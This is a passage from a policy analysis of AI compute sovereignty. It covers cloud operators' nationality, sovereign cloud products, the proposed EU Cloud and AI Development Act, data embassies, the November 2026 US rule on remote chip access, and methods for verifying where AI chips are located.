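| Other foreign company | 12% | About 0% | 1% | 0% |
| None identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies run fairly few of the projects, but many of the largest. Their share is higher among projects that the sources described as having AI uses.

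The last row is the main weakness, because more than half the projects have no identified operator, in part because operators of planned data centers often haven't been announced. American companies' share of investment is 48 percent if they run none of these projects and 84 percent if they run all of them. Among projects with a known operator, their share is about 75 percent.

Other choices could bias the results too. The search question mentioned "partnerships with large companies", which may have turned up more foreign partnerships than a random sample would. A given sum also buys more computing in some countries than in others. Collection ended in the third quarter of 2024, so the data excludes two years of rapid building. The researchers put the share of investment under foreign operators at about 53 percent by adding the Chinese figure to the American one, although some of the Chinese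 companies' data centers are in China. The dataset is good evidence that local data centers often have foreign operators, but it can't give a precise share for any one country.

Richardson and colleagues also estimate how much of the world's computing the US government could claim authority over. They start from a figure by Synergy Research Group, a market research company, that 54 percent of capacity is in the United States. To this they add the American operators' share of the rest:

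0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) ≈ 0.76, or 76 percent.

The sum mixes two measures, because Synergy's figure is a share of capacity in very large data centers and the 48 percent is a share of investment. The sum is also an estimate of legal claims, which other governments may resist.

*Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 partnership in the United Arab Emirates in which the Emirati company G42 owns the physical infrastructure and Microsoft has operational control. The country gets advanced computing on its own soil, but Microsoft, an American company, makes many of the decisions about security and compliance.

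### A test with three levels

Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu divide the question into three levels in *AI Compute Sovereignty*, the study behind the later Oxford count. They ask how much AI computing a country has on its territory, which countries the companies that own the data centers come from, and which countries the chip vendors come from.

The 33 countries with AI chips in their cloud regions have at least some control at the first level. At the second, according to ITPro, only the United States, China and a handful of European countries have data centers run by domestic cloud companies. The researchers acknowledge that smaller local providers, which they didn't count, may add to some countries' capacity. At the third level, most of the chips come from Nvidia, so even a French company's data center in France will usually depend on an American vendor.

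These levels matter for different reasons. France's dependence on American chips matters when it needs more chips or replacements. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) reports that US export controls delayed Kazakhstan's first supercomputer by holding up its Nvidia chips. An American chip in a French data center doesn't give a US court any claim to the data on it, but an American operator can receive an order about data or services already in use.

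Chinese suppliers create the same kind of dependence. CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, reports that the Chinese developer Zhipu AI sells foreign governments "sovereign" packages of Chinese models and hardware to run in their own buildings. The buyer hosts the AI at home but still relies on China for the technology.

### What a sovereign cloud changes

Large cloud companies have responded to these worries with products they call *sovereign clouds*. Meinhardt and colleagues, at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, surveyed what Microsoft, Google and AWS offer. The institute has received money from all three companies, and one of the researchers consults for Google, but their findings are not favorable to the products.

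In the simplest offer, the American company stays in charge and adds technical controls. Customers of Microsoft's version can keep their encryption keys outside Microsoft's cloud and withdraw access at any time, which makes the stored data unreadable to Microsoft. This protects a hospital's archive, but it does less to protect a patient's record while an AI assistant is working on it, unless the cloud also offers confidential computing.

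Some offers also limit administrator access to people inside the EU. This can make a secret foreign order harder to carry out, since someone in Europe would have to obey it and might break European law by doing so. But these staff still work for a company that takes instructions from its American parent.

Microsoft and AWS have promised to fight in court any order to suspend their services in Europe, and to pay compensation if they disclose data in breach of GDPR. Meinhardt and colleagues read these promises as an admission that the companies remain exposed to US law. In June 2025, a French Senate committee asked Anton Carniaux, the director of public and legal affairs at Microsoft France, whether he could guarantee under oath that the company would never pass French citizens' data to US authorities without France's agreement. He said he couldn't, but added that it had never happened.

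Losing access to a service is a separate risk from disclosure, and the US government isn't always the cause. In July 2025, Microsoft suspended email and other services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the EU imposed sanctions on it. Nayara sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within days. The suspended services were office programs, but a supplier that runs a customer's AI model could suspend it in the same way.

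A second kind of offer changes the legal entity that runs the cloud. In France, the defense company Thales owns most of S3NS, which runs on Google's technology, and the French companies Orange and Capgemini own Bleu, which runs on Microsoft's. Each operator is French and its staff control administrators' access, so a US order to Google or Microsoft should not reach the data. AWS instead set up a European Sovereign Cloud that is separate from its global network and staffed only by EU residents, but AWS owns it outright through German subsidiaries. Meinhardt and colleagues conclude that it gives narrower legal protection than the French ventures, which makes sense because the CLOUD Act depends on whether a company controls the data. S3NS and Bleu still need their American partners' software, though, and would struggle to maintain their services for long without it.

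The strongest offer is a cloud disconnected from the provider's global network, and sometimes from the internet. Local staff with security clearance run it in the customer's building or another secure site. If the separation is real, nobody in the United States can copy the data or shut the system down remotely. Meinhardt and colleagues question how complete the separation is in practice, and cite a warning that many European defense agencies may still be exposed to a "kill switch". A hospital using a disconnected system would need staff to bring in each update and new model by hand, and it couldn't borrow capacity from other data centers on a busy day.

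These products vary widely in how much they help with the third premise. A hospital that wants to keep its stored records from a foreign court may only need to hold its own encryption keys, while one that has to keep working through a cutoff needs local staff who can run the system without outside help.

### The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act

With its proposed *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), the European Commission is trying to write such distinctions into law. The Commission reports that three non-EU companies control over 70 percent of Europe's cloud market, and that European providers' share fell from 29 percent in 2017 to 15 percent in 2022. It warns that foreign laws could compel access to data and that foreign decisions could interrupt a service. It also wants to triple the EU's data center capacity within five to seven years.

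Großwald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement* summarizes the act's four assurance levels. The first requires infrastructure in the EU. The second requires a provider to demonstrate independence from other countries, and the third adds European ownership, control and staff. The fourth requires full transparency and control over the supply chain. EU governments would assess the risks of different public services and decide which level each one needs.

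The proposal therefore treats location as the lowest level. According to Warso and Irion (2026), in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, most public services might never go above it. They put about 70 percent of public-sector activities at this level, because the act reserves the higher ones for services that matter to "public order". They add that the second level leaves room for sovereign clouds involving the large US companies, and that the assessment excludes hardware. Excluding hardware is odd, because the Commission's own scheme for judging cloud bids gives heavy weight to the supply chain. The Commission says that separate proposals on cybersecurity and chips deal with hardware.

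Other critics think the act goes too far. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI and the European Union's Digital-Sovereignty Trap* (2026) argues against excluding providers by nationality. It recommends relying on GDPR, narrow national security exceptions and ordinary procurement rules, and focusing on faster permits, more electricity and better access to capital.

The act is not yet law. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, must both agree to it. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) listed it as legislation in progress on November 18, 2026. Several European organizations support it, while others, mostly from outside the EU, call it discriminatory.

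### Data embassies

A country can also try to keep legal control of machines it hosts abroad. In a *data embassy*, the host state agrees by treaty to give another state's servers protections like those of an embassy. Estonia, which borders Russia and suffered large cyberattacks in 2007, signed the first such agreement with Luxembourg in 2017. It keeps copies of important government databases in a Luxembourg data center, and Luxembourg's officials may not enter Estonia's part of the site without permission. Estonia needed a special treaty because the ordinary rules on embassies were not written for servers.

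In April 2025, Saudi Arabia proposed a draft law that would extend the idea to AI. A foreign government could run a data center there for its own use and under its own law. A company in Saudi Arabia could also host foreign customers' data under the law of a designated foreign state.

A data embassy gives a country some legal control over servers hosted abroad, but that control depends on the host country keeping its word. Luxembourg still supplies the power and network connections for Estonia's data embassy, and its police could enter the server room. Estonia chose a friendly state and the arrangement has lasted, but a country that put its only AI servers in a less reliable state would be taking a much greater risk.

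### Exposure to physical attack

Estonia hosted data abroad mainly because data kept at home might be destroyed or captured in a crisis. This reverses the fourth premise, and Ukraine's experience supports Estonia's reasoning. Ukrainian law had kept government data out of public clouds, but parliament changed it about a week before Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. Microsoft later reported that an early Russian missile attack targeted a government data center, and that Ukraine had moved much of its data to data centers elsewhere in Europe.

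Commercial data centers are vulnerable too, as the drone attacks in the Gulf in 2026 showed. Cloud companies normally divide a region into several groups of data centers with separate power supplies, so that customers can keep running if one group fails. That wasn't enough in the Emirates, where the attacks affected two of AWS's three groups at once. Customers with copies in another country could switch to those, but this wasn't possible for any customer whose law or contract forbade foreign copies.

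A large AI data center is hard to hide from enemies as well as regulators. A backup copy of the weights is useless without enough chips to run it, so a government that wants its AI to survive an attack also needs spare computing, ideally far away, which for a small country may mean abroad.

Hosting AI at home still protects against some crises, because local machines may keep working if a cable breaks or an ally cuts off access. A hospital in Lyon has more reason to fear these disruptions than a missile strike, while a ministry in Tallinn has to plan for both.

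### Is managed dependence cheaper?

Few countries could satisfy all four premises without relying on foreigners, and some researchers think they shouldn't try. Tanner and colleagues argue that almost no country can be independent in every part of AI, from minerals to applications. They recommend "managed interdependence", in which a government works out where it depends on others, chooses a few dependencies to reduce, spreads the rest across several suppliers and insists on standards that make switching easy. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are among the donors to the two institutions behind their report, and all three would benefit if governments took this advice.

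Cost favors using computing abroad over building it at home, at least for countries without a large AI industry. Tanner and colleagues report that supporters of EuroStack, a plan for shared European digital infrastructure, want about €300 billion over ten years, and that even this wouldn't pay for a complete set of European AI technology. The World Bank says computing is easy to trade across borders, so governments should weigh the costs of a domestic data center against its benefits. Building projects also run into trouble fairly often. Richardson and colleagues found reports of delays, cancellations or other major setbacks for 12 percent of the projects they studied, and for 36 percent of those in Russia.

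Another option is to accept the dependence and manage it through diplomacy. Lehdonvirta raised this possibility for Britain in the Oxford Internet Institute's *Behind AI a massive infrastructure is changing geopolitics*, noting that British intelligence agencies reportedly store secrets on Amazon's platform. Britain already depends on the United States in many other ways, so one more may change little.

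This works only as long as the other side wants the relationship to continue. Spreading purchases over several suppliers helps if one of them fails or raises its prices. It helps much less against a decision by the US government, because the most viable rivals to the big American companies are also American, as Meinhardt and colleagues point out. Suppliers can also change their plans for business reasons. OpenAI shelved its Stargate UK data center project, which Britain had counted on for its sovereign AI plans.

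The Portulans Institute's *Programmable Sovereignty* takes a middle position. It argues that if a country has nothing to fall back on, its rules can be ignored when they matter most. It therefore recommends that countries own or share a small amount of computing, enough to make their dependence reversible.

For inference, this minimum may be small. Suppose French hospitals needed to keep answering a million questions a day during a cutoff, using an open-weight model with 100 billion weights. At the 5 × 10¹⁴ operations per question estimated for the Lyon example, that would take 5 × 10²⁰ operations a day. A chip rated at 10¹⁵ operations per second, roughly the speed of an H100, would do about 8.6 × 10¹⁸ a day if it averaged a tenth of its rated speed. The hospitals would therefore need about 58 chips, or eight servers, if questions arrived evenly around the clock. Allowing for busy hours and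 a second site might multiply that several times, but the total would still be far below the roughly 100,000 chips planned for each of the EU's "gigafactories" for training.

A fallback on this scale wouldn't let France train a competitor to the leading models. Its chips would probably still be American, but they would already be in France, so a ban on new sales wouldn't stop them from working. The hospitals would also need French staff who had practiced running the system without the supplier.

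## Should export controls follow the chip or its user?

Export controls traditionally apply when a chip crosses a border. Once the chip is abroad, its owner can let people anywhere use it over a network. Chinese companies, which couldn't buy Nvidia's best chips without a US license, have rented the same chips in Malaysia or Indonesia and used them from Shanghai or Shenzhen.

A US rule meant to close this gap took effect on November 19, 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued the rule, although BIS (2026) credited the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing it. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2026) can require an export license for a chip because of who will use it, even if the chip is going to a friendly country. It is an *interim final rule*, so it already applies while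 BIS collects comments, which are due by January 19, 2027.

### Why renting a chip was not an export

BIS concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion, and reaffirmed in 2014, that supplying computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to its export regulations. According to the law firm briefing *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (Wiley, 2026), BIS in this period counted sending hardware or code out of the country as an export, along with letting someone abroad download software. It did not count letting a foreigner use software on an American server as long as the user received no code or controlled technology, and someone who rents a chip receives only the results of its calculations.

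The opinions became much more important after October 2022, when BIS began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China. It later extended the license requirement to companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent, wherever they wanted the chips delivered. A Shanghai company then needed a license to put H100 chips in its own building in Malaysia, but not to rent access to them from a Malaysian company.

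Nobody has published a reliable total for this trade, and BIS gave none when it announced the rule, but individual deals give some idea of the scale. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that INF Tech, a Shanghai developer, had gained access to about 2,300 of Nvidia's newest chips in an Indonesian data center. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company under investigation over possible export violations. That figure is a poor guide to how much computing Chinese companies rent, because it is for hardware and some of the chips may have gone to China itself.

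### Earlier attempts to close the gap

The Biden administration tried to solve the problem by controlling chips almost everywhere. Its AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS published on January 15, 2025, would have required licenses worldwide, sorted countries into tiers and limited how many advanced chips could go to many of them. It also covered the weights of some advanced closed models. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes the goal as keeping advanced AI from malicious actors while supplying countries and companies that accepted security conditions. A cap on a country's chips also limits how much computing anyone can rent there, so the rule would have restricted Chinese renters without identifying them, along with every other customer in those countries.

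The chip industry objected strongly. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA, 2025) complained that the government had drawn up a complex worldwide system without formally consulting the industry, and that the system could undermine American leadership. The association's members sell chips, so they had an interest in fewer restrictions, but allied governments protested too. In May 2025, when most of the duties were due to begin, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The November 2026 rule formally repeals it, including the controls on weights.

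BIS began asking about remote users in January 2026. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made it easier to export certain chips to China and Macau, by reviewing license applications case by case instead of presuming they would be refused. In return, applicants had to list remote users who were located in China or seven other places, including Russia and Iran, or whose ultimate parent was based there. The company receiving the chips also had to screen its customers. These conditions applied only to companies seeking that kind of license, so a Malaysian cloud company that already had its chips did not have to meet them.

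Congress has considered letting the Commerce Department regulate remote access directly, much as it regulates exports. Li's *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* reports that the House of Representatives passed a bill to do this, the Remote Access Security Act, by an overwhelming majority in mid-January 2026. The bill will lapse unless the Senate also passes it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. BIS issued its own rule under an existing law, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, so it can require a license only when there is an export or something that legally counts as one.

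### What the November 2026 rule requires

Suppose a data center company in Frankfurt orders 1,000 H100 chips from an American server maker and plans to rent them to an AI developer in Shanghai. Exports of these chips to Germany don't ordinarily need a license, and the buyer is German.

Under the new rule, the server maker needs a license if it has *knowledge* that the chips will go into a data center that supplies a significant volume of computing to a company like the Shanghai developer. US export regulations define knowledge to include awareness that something is highly probable, and a seller who deliberately avoids finding out may also count as knowing. So the server maker has to ask who will use the chips, and BIS expects it to check who owns or controls those customers. BIS will judge any license application case by case.

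The developer's nationality depends on where it or its *ultimate parent*, the company at the top of its chain of ownership, has its headquarters. The rule covers companies based in Macau or in Country Group D:5, a list of more than 20 countries under US arms embargoes that includes China. If the Shanghai developer rented the chips through a subsidiary in Singapore, the rule would still apply because the subsidiary's parent is Chinese.

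Using an independent middleman wouldn't necessarily get a Chinese company around the rule either. According to *米商務省、先端AIチップの「遠隔利用」を輸出規制に* (2026), a summary of the rule by the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, computing also counts as being "for" a Chinese company if a customer from elsewhere trains a model for it, takes part in the training or supplies it with a model. The license requirement applies only if the exporter knows about this.

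"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of *total processing performance* (TPP), a measure of chip speed. The 1,000 chips in Frankfurt come to about 15,800,000, so the server maker needs a license. The German company couldn't avoid this requirement by putting 500 chips in Frankfurt and 500 in Paris and running them together. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that BIS adds up the computing in "linked data centers", which are sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole, even if they are connected only digitally.

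The rule also covers a later change of use. The German company might rent its chips to a carmaker for two years and then switch to the Shanghai developer. Although no chip would cross a border, US export regulations treat a change of end use or end user within a foreign country as a "transfer". The owner or operator would then need the license, even if it had bought the chips secondhand and never dealt with the original exporter. Building the chips into a foreign-made server doesn't remove this requirement, because BIS does not apply its usual exception for foreign products with only a small share of American content.

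Data centers already supplying this much computing to Chinese companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Otherwise they must stop or "face future export restrictions". Withholding future chips is easier to enforce abroad than a fine, and the threat should worry any data center that plans to keep buying American hardware. It is weaker against a company that already has all the chips it needs.

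*Commercial recommender systems* are exempt if the companies involved report to BIS, which considers these systems less of a threat to national security. Online shops and social media companies use them to rank, filter or recommend products and posts based on people's behavior or past purchases. The exemption doesn't cover any system that generates text, images, video or software, even if it also makes recommendations. But the same H100s can rank videos and train a language model later the same day. The exemption therefore depends on someone knowing what the chips are doing, which is harder to establish than who rented them.

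A separate part of the rule requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them remotely. BIS thinks chips sent to these countries are more likely than usual to end up with companies or countries that aren't allowed to have them. Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent don't need the license, but the exporter must report the sale. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. The Chip Security Act aims to find out whether a chip is still where the exporter sent it, which is a different task from finding out who is using it.

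The system still depends on a chip being exported or transferred abroad, so it doesn't obviously apply to a Chinese company that rents chips located in Virginia. That may worry the US government less, because it can investigate a Virginia data center with its own police and courts.

### How much computing is 12,000,000 TPP?

BIS adopted TPP in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) as a way to compare chips that do arithmetic at different levels of precision. A chip can do more operations per second if it uses shorter numbers. An H100 can do about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or about 1,979 trillion on 8-bit numbers. TPP multiplies the speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length of the numbers in bits:

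989 × 16 ≈ 15,800, and 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800.

Both calculations give the same TPP, so a manufacturer can't make a chip look weaker by quoting its speed at only one precision. If the results differ, the highest one counts. The official formula gives the same result by counting "multiply-accumulate" steps, each of which is one multiplication and one addition, and doubling the total.

The threshold of 12,000,000 TPP is therefore equal to about 760 H100 chips, at 15,800 TPP each. It is equal to 2,500 chips with a TPP of 4,800, one of the cutoffs BIS uses to define an advanced chip, but only 300 chips in Nvidia's later GB200 systems, which have a TPP of roughly 40,000 per chip. INF Tech's 2,300 chips in Indonesia would have totaled about 92 million TPP, nearly eight times the threshold.

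To see what a cluster at the threshold could train, divide 12,000,000 by 16. The result is 750,000 trillion, or 7.5 × 10¹⁷, operations per second at 16-bit precision. Assume, as before, that the chips average 40 percent of that speed. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds:

7.5 × 10¹⁷ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Training with 8-bit numbers could roughly double this.

A cluster at the threshold is far too small to train a leading model. The research group Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The cluster would need more than 50 years to do that, and the largest training runs have probably grown since. It would need about 13 months to reach even the EU AI Act's line of 10²⁵ FLOP.

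A cluster at the threshold could still train an older model such as V3, which impressed much of the industry when the Chinese company DeepSeek released it in December 2024. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, with 37 billion weights in use for each one. At the common estimate of six operations per weight for each token, the training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which the cluster could do in a little over four months. Under the export rule, Chinese companies can therefore rent enough computing to train a good model by the standards of 2024, but nowhere near enough for a leading model of 2026. Since the threshold is fixed, the gap between what it permits and what the leading developers use will widen if their training runs keep growing.

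BIS also wants to limit how much Chinese companies can *run* advanced models, but the threshold is less restrictive for this use. By the estimate used earlier for French hospitals, about 58 H100s could answer a million questions a day with a 100-billion-weight model, so a cluster of 760 could answer about 13 million. A Chinese company could also rent just under the threshold from each of ten unrelated data centers, which would work well for inference, though it would be awkward for training. BIS might treat those sites as linked, depending on how the customer connected them. Morrison Foerster names the threshold and the method of adding up sites as issues companies should consider commenting on.

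A cluster at the threshold would also be hard to spot from outside. Its 760 chips would fill 95 eight-chip servers and draw about a megawatt before cooling, a small fraction of what a large AI site uses. Satellite images and electricity records can help find a huge training site, but they are unlikely to reveal a Chinese company renting a few rooms in an ordinary data center. BIS will have to rely mainly on sales records, ownership checks and the operators' honesty.

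### Which "where" does the rule use?

The rule combines several tests, some about the machine's location and others about who uses it or for what.

| Part of the rule | What decides whether it applies | Meaning of "where" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| License for chips that serve Chinese companies | Headquarters of the customer or its ultimate parent | None of the five, because this is the nationality of the user |
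| Linked data centers | Whether the sites work as one | Physical position doesn't separate sites that a network joins |
| Later change of use | Who uses the chip now | Nationality of the user, even if the chip hasn't moved |
| License for the five named countries | Country where the chip will be | Legal territory |
| Exemption for American companies in those countries | Headquarters of the company receiving the chip, or of its ultimate parent | Usually the nationality of the operator |
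| Exemption for recommender systems | What the chip computes | None, because this is about use |

The five meanings of "where" leave out the user's nationality because it isn't a fact about where an AI runs. In the Lyon case, if a Chinese group bought the Irish firm, the doctor's request would still run in Frankfurt. But the cloud company would now have a customer with a Chinese parent, and would need to track how much computing that customer used. A medical assistant would be very unlikely to reach the threshold, so the doctor would notice no difference.

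The rule's new restriction applies to data centers outside countries under U.S. arms embargoes when their customers come from those countries. Johnson described the rule as restricting exports to "overseas data centers in countries under U.S. arms embargoes", but the United States already restricted those exports. His wording makes it easy to confuse where the customers come from with where the data center is. A data center manager in Frankfurt who read only the news report might wrongly conclude that the rule didn't apply there.

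With controls on chips, officials can check a chip's destination once, when the seller applies for a license, and the answer changes only if someone moves the chip. But the United States is worried about what Chinese companies can do with the computing, and a chip's location is no longer a good guide to that. Controls on users address this worry directly, but someone has to keep checking for as long as the chips are useful, because a data center can change customers quickly and a customer can change owners.

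### What the checks would cost

BIS estimated that companies would file about 970 more reports a year, which would take 440 hours and cost $16,720, or about 27 minutes and $17 per report, according to 日本時事新聞. That may be enough to fill in a form, but it is hardly enough to find out who ultimately owns a customer with a holding company in the Cayman Islands. A data center operator also needs to know whether its customers are working for someone else. Cloud providers that already check their customers will find this easier than companies that have only rented out space and servers.

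The threshold exempts data centers that rent a few dozen chips to Chinese customers, although they need to know their customers well enough to be sure the exemption applies. For a company that rents out a thousand or more, the checks will probably cost little compared with the hardware. Delays may cost more than the paperwork. A Malaysian company that has borrowed money to build a data center pays interest while it waits for BIS to approve its chips, with no guarantee of approval.

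The choice of countries is harder to defend on the evidence BIS has published. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out that BIS doesn't set out the evidence for each country, or explain how much it might have achieved by enforcing the old rules better. BIS may have intelligence it can't publish, but a government in Brasília or Bangkok that wants to get off the list has no public account of why BIS listed its country.

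American cloud companies also gain an advantage in these countries. To bring chips into Malaysia, a Malaysian company needs a license, while an American competitor needs only a report from the exporter. There is a security argument for this, because US courts and regulators can act against an American parent much more easily than against a foreign company. The American company must still get a license if it wants to rent computing power above the threshold to Chinese customers. But some countries on the list want data centers run by their own companies, and the exemption pushes them toward the foreign operators they are trying to depend on less.

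### Were earlier rentals already illegal?

BIS maintains that its older rules already covered some of the arrangements in which data centers rented chips to Chinese companies before November 2026. According to 日本時事新聞, these include arrangements in which a Chinese company was the main remote user, with more than 50 percent of a data center's computing. If BIS is right, some companies exported or transferred chips without a required license and may face penalties.

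Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about past deployments "significant but contestable". Wiley is more definite, writing that before this rule, US export controls didn't bar data centers from giving remote access to users in places where exporting the chips themselves would require a license. The companies' best evidence is the pair of opinions from 2009 and 2014. As the law firm describes them, the opinions advised the industry that supplying computing capacity was not subject to the regulations, and they made no exception for customers who used most of a data center.

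BIS can answer that the opinions concerned the service, while its later rules concerned the chips. Since those rules required a license to export chips *for* a company with a Chinese parent, BIS could argue that building a data center mainly to serve one Chinese customer was a way of exporting chips for that customer. BIS also says it had intended since 2023 to stop Chinese companies from training models on servers in other countries. This reading makes sense for a data center that a Chinese company planned and paid for. It is less convincing when one customer of a general cloud provider happened to grow past 50 percent, because the provider would have had little reason to think that a legal service had become illegal.

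Because of the dispute, an existing operator that applies for a license during the 90-day period has to tell BIS about a service that BIS may regard as a past violation, while one that doesn't apply has to drop the customer or risk losing access to new chips. BIS could ease this choice by promising not to penalize operators that disclose such services, but that would also protect any that had knowingly broken the older rules.

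### Would Chinese companies switch to Chinese chips?

A common objection to US chip controls is that they create customers for China's chip industry. If Chinese developers can't rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia, they have more reason to buy from Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips. They would also adapt their software to Huawei's chips, which would make it harder for Nvidia to win them back.

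Some inference is already moving to Huawei chips. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026), DeepSeek said in December 2026 that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model. DeepSeek also published the software it uses to run the model on those chips, which makes it easier for other companies to switch. Companies can also move their inference to Huawei hardware gradually.

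Supply is a bigger obstacle, especially for training. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), Epoch AI estimated that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centers in China, had about 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. China has abundant energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones are less energy-efficient. The comparison suggests that China would struggle to replace a large amount of rented American computing quickly, although two sites don't show how much computing each country has in total.

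If Huawei can't make enough chips for its existing customers, gaining more customers won't increase its output in the short run. Chinese developers would compete for the same supply and pay more for it. The November rule also restricts supply directly by narrowing the ways chip designers based in China can have advanced chips made abroad, making it harder for them to get around the limits of Chinese factories.

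The objection is stronger over several years. Higher prices and guaranteed customers would help Huawei pay for new factories, and its software would improve as more developers used it. Supporters of the controls reply that the Chinese government wants to replace American chips anyway, and would support Huawei even if Nvidia chips were easy to rent. They are probably right about the government's intentions. But private developers also choose which chips to use, and DeepSeek and its competitors have less reason to put up with a weaker chip if they can rent a better one in Johor.

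The benefit to the United States is therefore likely to be greatest in the next few years, while Huawei is short of chips, and the drawbacks may come later. That trade-off is reasonable if the US government thinks the next few years of AI development matter most, but worse if Chinese developers can already do most of what worries the government with the computing they have at home. In that case, the rule would hurt data centers in Malaysia and Brazil without limiting China much.

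## How can a regulator check where a chip is?

In this section, "where" means the chip's physical location. A chip that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia stays in Malaysia, but smugglers move chips to China, where US officials can't inspect them and the seller can't get them back.

Nvidia, the largest seller, denied the problem for years. In May 2025, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of any diversion and pointed out that one of the company's systems weighs nearly two tonnes. On December 3, 2026, he told a Senate committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips. Caro (2026), in *The question Nvidia was built not to ask*, compares the two statements and argues that Nvidia built its business so that it never had to know where its chips ended up.

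### How many chips have smugglers taken to China?

Prosecutors and journalists have uncovered more than ten smuggling schemes, which give a minimum for the number of chips smuggled. In *Diversion and resale* (2026), Epoch AI added up the diverted or missing chips in such cases and found that, by the end of 2025, they had the combined computing power of nearly 300,000 H100s, or nearly 300,000 *H100-equivalents*. After allowing for undetected smuggling, Epoch AI's median estimate is 660,000, and it is 90 percent confident that the total lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

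Epoch AI says the known smuggling cases equal roughly a quarter of the computing power China bought legally or made itself, which puts this lawful supply at about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Smuggled chips would then make up about a fifth of China's total at the low end of the range, a third at the median and well over half at the high end.

Most of the uncertainty comes from undetected smuggling. In Tavenner's interview *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026), Jacob Feldgoise, who wrote CSET's October 2026 report *Tracking AI Chips* with Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, compares smuggling to an iceberg. Nobody knows whether 50 or 90 percent of it is hidden. If 300,000 H100-equivalents are visible, the total would be 600,000 with 50 percent hidden and 3 million with 90 percent hidden. The higher total is nearly twice the top of Epoch AI's range. The known cases may also be a poor sample, since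 investigators are more likely to catch large or careless smugglers.

Other published figures are given in chips instead of computing power. Tavenner cites an estimate of over 450,000 advanced chips in 2024 and 2025. The Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit that campaigns for chip tracking, puts the number for 2024 at 140,000. Neither figure can be compared directly with Epoch AI's estimate, because one chip in Nvidia's GB200 systems counts as about two and a half H100s by the TPP measure.

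Direct evidence of individual purchases is stronger but covers far fewer chips. The research group C4ADS (2026) found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026, for $1.7 million. The sellers had bundled the chips into much larger contracts.

Smugglers can divert a chip at any sale in the supply chain. Foreign factories make most of the chips that American companies sell abroad, so many never pass through the United States. A chip may then go from a server maker to a distributor, a reseller and finally a user. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* describes shell companies that buy chips in unrestricted countries and pass them on. In one case Bloomberg reported, more than 8,000 chips worth $300 million reached Russia in six months through an Indian pharmaceutical company.

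BIS looks for diversion using trade and license records, intelligence, industry tips, companies' reports of their own violations and occasional visits to buyers abroad. US authorities have also hidden tracking devices in some shipments they considered risky, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). A tracker can reveal that a crate went to the wrong port, but it is little use for monitoring thousands of chips over their years in a data center. The think tank IAPS, in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), blames BIS's difficulties largely on a small budget and outdated technology. The Trump administration has asked for $450 million for the bureau in 2027, but IAPS doesn't think that would be enough.

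### Measuring distance with a clock

*Ping-based location verification* uses the fact that no signal travels faster than light. If a chip answers a message quickly enough, it must be nearby. A check could work like this:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret key inside the chip and keeps a record of the matching public key. Nvidia's H100 already has a key of this kind, for confidential computing.
2. A trusted server in a known place sends the chip a *challenge*, which is a random number that nobody could have predicted, and starts a clock.
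3. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
4. The server stops the clock and uses the public key to check that the right chip signed the right number.

The signal has gone to the chip and back, and the chip has spent some time signing. The server can therefore calculate the greatest distance at which the chip could be:

distance ≤ signal speed × (round-trip time − processing time) ÷ 2

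Suppose an exporter sold a chip to a company in Singapore, and a server in Singapore sends the chip a request and gets a signed reply 15 milliseconds later. Light in a vacuum covers about 300 km per millisecond, so even if signing took no time, the chip can be at most 300 × 15 ÷ 2 = 2,250 km away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, and light would need more than 17 milliseconds for the round trip, so the chip can't be there, whatever route the signal took.

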